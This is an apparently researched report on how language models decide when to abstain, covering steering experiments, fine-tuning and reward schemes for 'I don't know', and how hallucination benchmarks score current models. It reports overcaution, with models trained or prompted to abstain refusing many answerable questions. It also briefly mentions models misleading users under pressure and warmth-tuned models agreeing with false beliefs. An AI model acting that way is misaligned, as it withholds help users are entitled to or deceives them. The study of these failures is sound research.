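Two studies from November 2026 show what happens without that selectivity. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from three kinds of unanswerable question: questions about passages that lack the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. The directions had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 means identical. The researchers combined them into one shared direction and added it at a constant strength to every question.

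They tested three models on answerable questions the models had previously attempted. With the push, the models abstained on 78 to 100% of the questions from the original datasets and on 88 to 93% of trivia questions from a dataset that hadn't been used to find the direction. With a random push of the same size, the models abstained at most 13% of the time. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama answered that there was no record of such a person.

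The push raised abstention even on small talk, from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama responded to a casual greeting by pointing out that there had been no earlier conversation. Pushing the other way suppressed abstention and weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests.

These results overstate how readily doubt would spread in practice. Lim and colleagues chose a push strong enough to bring abstention on answerable questions close to its maximum, so it could override almost any confidence. Under the milder push that Kumaran and colleagues used, described earlier, Gemma still answered a third of the questions.

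Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used pairs of questions that differed only in the reason to abstain, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. In the small model Qwen3-4B, adding the direction for missing knowledge made the model abstain more on questions about invented things and on questions it could answer. The directions for missing knowledge and for ambiguous questions also affected each other's questions. The results were nearly the same with and without a chain of thought.

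Other experiments suggest that a model has more than one such setting. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two directions in reasoning models that stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. One, associated with commitment to an answer, moved the stated number by less than one point on average, while the other, for stated confidence, lowered it by more than two points at almost every starting level.

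*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also found that a push changed the model's stated confidence when applied at a token next to the finished answer, but not when applied at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses the first word of the answer. The paper concludes that stated confidence comes from an assessment of how well the answer fits the question rather than from the signals that produce the answer. If so, training could lower stated confidence in law without weakening the process that produces answers in mathematics.

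### How overlap makes doubt spread

Suppose a model gets 54 of 60 mathematics questions and 12 of 40 law questions right, as in the earlier worked example, but its confidence now varies within each subject. In mathematics, it is 95% confident in 40 answers, of which 38 are right, and 80% confident in the other 20, of which 16 are right. In law, it is 40% confident in 20 answers, of which 8 are right, and 20% confident in the other 20, of which 4 are right. If it abstains below 50%, it answers all the mathematics questions and none of the law questions, which avoids 28 wrong answers but also loses 12 right ones.

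Now suppose the model can't tell its 20 harder mathematics questions from its 20 easier law questions. It gets 24 of these 40 right, so its calibrated confidence in each is 60%, and no threshold gives the same result as before.

| Confidence in the two subjects | Threshold | Right answers in mathematics | Wrong answers in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 50% | 54 | 0 |
| Overlapping | 50% | 54 | 12 |
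| Overlapping | 70% | 38 | 0 |

When confidence overlaps, the developer must either accept 12 wrong answers in law or lose 16 right answers in mathematics. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so only better discrimination would remove the conflict.

A general increase in doubt also does more harm when subjects overlap. Suppose training lowers every confidence value by 15 points and the threshold stays at 50%. With separated subjects, the harder mathematics questions fall from 80% to 65%, and the model still answers them. With overlapping subjects, they fall from 60% to 45%, and the model loses 16 right answers. If training lowered confidence by 35 points, the model would lose those 16 answers even with separated subjects. Roughly this happened when Lim and colleagues pushed hard for doubt on every question.

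### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest way to train abstention is to show a model when to say "I don't know". R-Tuning, a method from 2024, first has the model answer a set of training questions. As *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the method then keeps the correct answer in the training example for each question the model got right, and replaces it with "I don't know" for each question the model got wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to answer the first kind of question and decline the second.

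The method often makes models decline too many questions (over-abstention). An and colleagues attribute this to a "grey zone", where the activations for questions the model got right overlap with those for questions it got wrong. Two similar questions can end up in different groups because the model guessed one correctly and made a formatting mistake on the other. The model then has to learn opposite responses to questions it can hardly tell apart.

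The way models choose their answers may make this worse. Suppose a model gets 60% of a group of similar questions right. After sorting, "I don't know" is the target for the other 40%, so fine-tuning should give that reply a probability of about 40%. If the model splits the remaining 60% between two answers, at 35% and 25%, "I don't know" becomes the most probable single reply. A model that always picks the most probable reply will then decline a question it would probably have got right.

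*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured over-abstention in models that could use both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. After fine-tuning for abstention, Trust-Align 3B declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%. But it attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The accuracy of a larger, 7-billion-parameter version fell from 57.9% to 24.5%.

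After fine-tuning, the smaller model declined 395 answerable questions. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 43.2% of those correctly, not far below its 49.1% on all answerable questions, so the fine-tuned model was not very good at picking out the questions it would have got wrong. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining "rather than beyond it".

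### Rewards for declining

Reinforcement learning lets a developer set the reward for abstaining directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average by answering, so abstaining scores higher when *p* is below (1 + *r*)/2. They trained two small models, Granite and Qwen, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen 67.5%.

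| Reward for "I don't know" | Abstaining pays below | Granite declined | Granite right | Qwen declined | Qwen right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to answer every question until the break-even point passed its average accuracy, then decline them all. Granite came close to this. Qwen changed more gradually, and at the highest reward about 82% of the answers it still gave were right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but the same reward clearly had very different effects on the two models.

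Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could cause lasting damage. After an R-Tuning stage, about 60% of Granite's replies were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it answered 21.3% of mathematics questions correctly, down from about 50% originally. It was right on only 39% of the questions it still attempted, so the training had made its answers worse as well as making it abstain too often.

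### Attempts to limit over-abstention

An and colleagues tried to solve the problem by removing borderline questions from the training data. They trained a linear probe to separate questions the model had answered correctly from those it had got wrong, then kept only the quarter of the training questions farthest from the probe's boundary. They trained on TriviaQA and also tested on three unfamiliar datasets.

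The helpfulness score combines how many known questions the model still answers correctly with how often its answers are right. On school science questions, Llama3-8B scored 83.3 when prompted to decline if unsure, 69.9 after R-Tuning and 81.9 with the filtered data. R-Tuning on trivia therefore made the model less helpful in science, a stronger subject, and filtering recovered most of the loss. With Qwen3-8B, however, R-Tuning raised the science score from 81.8 to 86.5 and filtering brought it back to 81.8, so even the older method doesn't always cause spillover.

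Another remedy is to penalise unnecessary abstention. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for declining to answer and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the missing information. On an answerable question, it earned 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for declining.

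With the penalty, the model should be more confident that a question is unanswerable before declining it. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving a question if it is answerable, and can always explain what is missing if it isn't. Without the penalty, declining is the better choice once the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 37.5%. With the penalty, that threshold rises to about 62%.

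| Training | Right on answerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in the data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The penalty recovered 11 points of accuracy and kept most of the improvement on unanswerable questions. But the model trained without unanswerable questions was another 10 points more accurate, so learning to abstain still reduced accuracy. On *DeclineCraft*'s questions, the finished model scored 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for the model it was trained from.

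Learned abstention can also fail to spread when it should. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. Without the instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned abstention generalised poorly across domains.

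By contrast, *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten training steps on a single unanswerable problem were enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. How far abstention spreads evidently depends on the cue the model learns for it. An instruction in the prompt is easy to recognise and remove, but nothing comparable marks a question as belonging to a weak subject.

None of these studies trained a model to doubt its answers in one subject and then measured how its stated confidence changed in a stronger one. The nearest case is the experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which GPT-3 learned to state its confidence on hard arithmetic problems and was then underconfident on easier ones.

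### When an "unknown" option is enough

Models can abstain too much without new training. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered average accuracy from 79.4% to 59.5%. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, although every puzzle had a true or false answer. When the researchers removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the puzzles they had marked "Unknown".

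The models chose random words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean" nearly as often as "Unknown". In one response, the model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. A separate classifier classified the models' reasoning as supporting the correct verdict in 40.6% of the cases where they chose "Unknown".

Ling and colleagues conclude that models partly imitate abstention instead of reporting real uncertainty, but their figures also show that the models were somewhat selective about which puzzles they declined. About 91% of the answers they chose to give were right, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. On the puzzles they had declined, they scored 66% when made to answer. Since guessing gets half of true-or-false puzzles right, that is the score expected if they could solve about a third of those puzzles and guessed the rest.

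The format may also have misled the models. In puzzles like these, "unknown" is often the correct answer because the premises don't settle the question. When asked why they had chosen "unknown", the models gave the puzzle as the reason, rather than their own ability, in at least 94.6% of cases. Their answers may therefore have been logical mistakes rather than expressions of doubt about their ability.

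The option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where accuracy changed by −4.2 to +0.4 points. Jha and colleagues found a similarly small drop on their medical questions, about 2 points for each model before training.

A general instruction can do more damage than an extra option. *Dr. No* (2026) prompted models not to guess when answering questions about images. On one benchmark, they handled unanswerable questions much better, but their accuracy on answerable ones collapsed. The paper calls such prompts a "coarse global control". One would expect the same effect from raising the confidence threshold for answering when the models' confidence on strong and weak questions overlaps.

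### Whether a confident manner helps

People who worry that doubt will spread assume that a confident manner is worth protecting in strong subjects. Such a manner may make answers clearer, but it may not affect whether they are right. No study appears to have trained a model only to sound more confident and then measured its accuracy, so the evidence comes from related experiments, most of which used prompts.

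*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) added 50 different phrases to factual questions and had the model complete each phrase with an answer. GPT-3 got 40% right on average after phrases expressing certainty and 47% after hedged ones. Verbs that presuppose a fact, such as "know" and "realize", caused most of the loss in accuracy. Accuracy on capital cities was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases.

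Hedging was not generally better than adding no phrase. On trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 42% after "I'm certain it's", 56% after a phrase that included "maybe", and 63% with no added phrase. In a common set of training text, hedged wording tended to accompany answers on question-and-answer websites, while certain wording tended to accompany questions. GPT-3 may therefore have been imitating the text in which such phrases occur. The difference was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 79.3% after expressions of certainty and 82.2% after hedges.

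A test on newer models found that prompting them to be persuasive had little effect on how often they misled users. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, gave three open models either a neutral prompt or one that asked for the correct answer, delivered as persuasively as possible. On two sets of scenarios that put models under pressure to mislead, the persuasive prompt changed the rate of misleading the user by at most four percentage points, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. The test did not measure how often the models were right. The persuasive prompt also stressed factual correctness, which could have hidden some harm from the tone.

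Zhang and colleagues found that asking models to state their confidence didn't change their accuracy on eight classification tasks. Approval and criticism in the prompt both raised the confidence the models stated, while that confidence became less closely related to answer probability.

Telling a model that it is an expert can make it less accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of an expert persona lowered scores on MMLU exam questions. On a separate test of open-ended replies, long personas improved writing and information extraction but worsened answers in coding, mathematics and the humanities. An expert persona changes more than the model's confidence, so these results don't show which part of the persona caused the harm.

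Training a model to speak differently can also affect its accuracy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they agreed with users' false beliefs more often. The experiment tested warmth rather than confidence, but it shows that developers can't assume a change of tone won't affect the content.

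Tentative language may be useful within a chain of thought. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that expressions such as "maybe" and "option", which keep several possibilities open, were important for performance. They also tended to raise the probability the model gave to its output. A model can therefore consider alternatives as it reasons and still be confident in its answer.

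## How current public models balance answering against admitting ignorance

The leading models of late 2026 differ greatly in how readily they admit ignorance. On a test of hard factual questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most right answers, but on the rest it answers wrongly more often than it declines. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer right answers and hardly any wrong ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want their models to be open about uncertainty. Developers don't disclose their full training methods, so differences between released models are better evidence of what is possible than of how to achieve it.

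### What developers ask for

Anthropic publishes a description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, and uses it in training. In this document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith treat calibration as part of honesty. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, acknowledge when it lacks relevant knowledge, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This requires both that the model's confidence fit the evidence and that its words express that confidence accurately. A model that is very confident in a false association, and says so, meets only the second requirement.

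Askell and Carlsmith are equally critical of needless hedging. They consider deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, dishonest, and they reject help of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind. They also expect training in even a narrow behaviour to have broad effects. For example, a model that learned to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turned to emotions, even where this did the user no good, might become generally more concerned with covering itself than with helping. A rule to hedge every legal answer could plausibly do the same, though Askell and Carlsmith give no measurements of how broad such effects are.

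OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, with a new framework of five values. One is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October 2025 version lists admitting doubt among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the latest version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

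OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Honesty and transparency improved along with most other areas, but Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test also can't measure calibration, because that takes many graded answers and there are fewer than three conversations per clause on average.

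### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

A better source on what models actually do is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in November 2025. Its questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports three main figures:

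Accuracy = right / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

A model can lower this rate just by declining more questions. The model in the earlier worked example can answer 54 of 60 mathematics questions and 12 of 40 law questions correctly. The table shows what happens if it answers everything, declines all the law questions, or declines questions at random. All the figures are invented.

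| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 66% | 34% | 0% | 100% | 32 |
| Declines law | 54% | 6% | 40% | 13% | 48 |
| Declines half at random | 33% | 17% | 50% | 25% | 16 |
| Declines nine in ten at random | 6.6% | 3.4% | 90% | 3.6% | 3 |

The model in the last row has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but it abstains at random rather than on the questions it would get wrong. The net score reveals this because random abstention removes right answers along with wrong ones.

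The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the model that declines law questions learns to answer 20 of those 40 correctly. It now has 74 right answers, 20 abstentions and the same 6 wrong answers as before. Its hallucination rate still rises from 13% to 23%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, and the number of those questions has fallen from 46 to 26. A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high rate and still be wrong fairly seldom.

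*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a First Page Sage finding that AI platforms that declined to answer more often also hallucinated less. On a fixed set of questions, declining more often leaves fewer chances to be wrong, so the finding doesn't show that the platforms could identify which questions to decline.

### Scores of the current models

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads version 1.1 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It gets 12% of questions wrong, which is the difference between the two scores, and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, although rounding in the published scores means it could be anywhere from 51 to 63%.

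Voss reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had not yet released generally in mid-November. This was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis confirms the figure, rounded to 4%, for the model's medium reasoning setting. The rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, so the model hallucinates less often than the 4.2% of the time that Voss describes. Its accuracy must be between 45% and about 65%, because a higher accuracy would have put its net score among the top three. It therefore gives wrong answers to only about 2% of all questions.

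| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45–65% | about 2% | 33–53% | 4% | 95–98% |

Gemini 4 Carbon evidently has a good signal of which facts it knows, and a high threshold for answering. Random abstention doesn't change how often the remaining answers are right, so a model that declined at random would need to know the answers to at least 95% of the questions to be this accurate. Even Fable 5.2 would reach only 88% if it correctly answered every question it now declines or partly answers.

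Some other models with low rates probably have few other strengths. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate in version 1.1, at 8%. In the previous version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. Models of this size store few facts, so they almost certainly get such rates by declining to answer nearly every question. The comparison is therefore more meaningful when limited to models above a minimum accuracy, such as the 45% that Voss mentions.

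No OpenAI model is among the top three on any of the three measures in version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, but the previous version's leaderboard allows a comparison between GPT and Claude. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score there, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 43, though Fable 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and 24% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 73%. GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, so it got at most 65% right. Given its net score, it got at most 21% wrong, a hallucination rate of no more than about 60%.

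More reasoning doesn't seem to make Claude decline more. Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% to 79% over its three highest reasoning settings, while the share of questions it leaves unanswered or partly answered stays at 9 or 10%. The same was true of an older model, s1.1, on AbstentionBench.

Memorising the published questions probably has little effect on models' scores. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions in October 2026. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

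### The price of an error

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but many users would choose a different penalty. The rule of Kalai and colleagues sets penalties of 3 and 9 points for confidence thresholds of 75% and 90%, and these penalties change the ranking. The calculation uses both the lowest and highest possible accuracy for Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Cost of an error | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% right | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65% right |
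|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 67 | 43 | 64 |
| 3 points | 43 | 38 | 61 |
| 9 points | −29 | 24 | 52 |

Depending on its true accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes Fable 5.2 once the penalty for an error reaches 1.3 to 3.5 times the reward for a right answer. These figures assume each model's answers stay fixed, but a model might abstain more if the prompt stated a higher penalty. They still show that neither balance is better for every use. Someone brainstorming explanations may accept 12 errors in 100 questions to get more right answers.

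Errors in legal work can be expensive. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. When an error can lead to fines this large, even an answer that is 95% likely to be right may need checking.

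### Changes from one release to the next

A new version of a model can shift this balance without scoring better. The older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave Claude Fable 5 an accuracy of 65% and a net score of 43, the same net score that Fable 5.1 later received.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% | 43 |
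| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

Fable 5.1 answered about four more questions in every hundred, with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models, describe a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower.

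One explanation is that Fable 5.1 knows no more than Fable 5 but has a lower confidence threshold for answering. In that case, half of its additional answers were right, which is the rate at which answering neither raises nor lowers the net score. But Fable 5.1 may instead have learned several new facts and also begun to guess more on others. The totals fit both explanations. Either way, a developer would judge Fable 5.1 better than Fable 5 on accuracy alone and worse on hallucination rate alone.

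Fable 5.2, a newer Claude model, gives more right answers than Fable 5.1 and about half as many wrong ones. Its 79% accuracy and 12% errors come from version 1.1 of the test, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, so the comparison with Fable 5.1 probably understates the improvement.

Google's models have changed even more. When AA-Omniscience launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. It answered 54% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest, or about 40% of the whole test. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon answers between 45 and 65% of a harder set correctly and about 2% incorrectly. Models with this much knowledge can evidently differ in how readily they guess.

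The improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must guess confidently everywhere to do well on what it knows. It doesn't rule out some loss of accuracy from training to abstain, because nobody outside Google can compare Gemini 4 Carbon with a version that had the same pretraining but no such training. Google may have used rewards for accurate confidence, fine-tuning on the model's own graded answers, or something else. Size, training data and reasoning methods also change between releases. Leaderboard entries aren't always single models either. The entry for Fable 5 lists Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so some of its answers may come from Opus.

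### What totals conceal about subjects

Overall scores can't show whether a model is equally confident across subjects. The invented model that declines all 40 law questions has 54 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. Another model could decline 40% of the questions in each subject, then get 35 mathematics questions right and 1 wrong, and 19 law questions right and 5 wrong. It would have the same accuracy, hallucination rate and net score, but it would be equally willing to answer in both subjects.

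Artificial Analysis publishes net scores for each domain, coloured from green for the domain's highest-scoring model to red for its lowest. A model can be green in law because the other models are worse, yet be much less reliable there than in software engineering. Checking whether a model is equally reliable across domains when it answers would require its numbers of right, wrong and declined answers in each one. If it declined far more often in the domains where its knowledge was weakest, and the answers it did give were right about equally often in every domain, its threshold for answering would be working as intended.

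Abstention is also a coarse measure of confidence. An answer given with 55% confidence counts the same as one given with 99%, and AA-Omniscience doesn't score the confidence that models state. Fable 5.2 might hedge on most of its 12 errors per hundred questions, or on none of them.

### Foreseeing success on whole tasks

Models that carry out long tasks face a similar decision before they begin. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed. Every model was overconfident, though most predicted their successes better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. The Claude models were an exception and got better at this from one generation to the next. Several models became more overconfident as they worked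 through tasks with many steps.

The researchers also let models choose whether to attempt tasks when failure was penalized. The choices were roughly rational given the models' own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Suppose success earns one point and failure loses one. If a model estimates its chance of success at 70%, accepting the task appears to gain 0.4 points on average, but if the true chance is 40%, accepting loses 0.2. In the two-stage account of Kumaran and colleagues, the fault is in the confidence signal, not the threshold. Showing models their earlier failures made some of them less overconfident and improved their decisions, but had little effect on others. All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. Results on AA-Omniscience have changed a lot since then, so current models may not do as badly.

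### Reliability on easy questions

A model should be highly confident in its strong subjects only if it is reliable there. Google DeepMind tested this with Humanity's First Exam, which it released on November 24, 2026. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes the questions as simple arithmetic, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. Each model answers each question repeatedly and gets credit only if it is right every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

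The score is stricter than ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model tries each question ten times. If it has the same chance of success on every attempt, it must be right 99.2% of the time to have a 92.4% chance of getting all ten right, and stating 99% confidence on every easy question would be almost exactly right. But if it always gets 92.4% of the questions right and gets the others right only half the time, its accuracy per attempt is 96.2%. A model that recognised its unreliable questions could then state 100% on most questions and 50% on the rest, whereas stating 96% on every question would not show which answers were unreliable.

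Most of these errors don't recur on every attempt. When one right answer among a model's attempts was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%. If GPT-6.2 Astra is one of them, as its first place suggests, at most 0.7 of the 7.6 percentage points it lost came from questions it always got wrong. Comparing its answers across attempts could detect the rest. Rojas notes that the results also shift with how much computation a model spends on each answer, and that the leaderboard covers only about 18 models.
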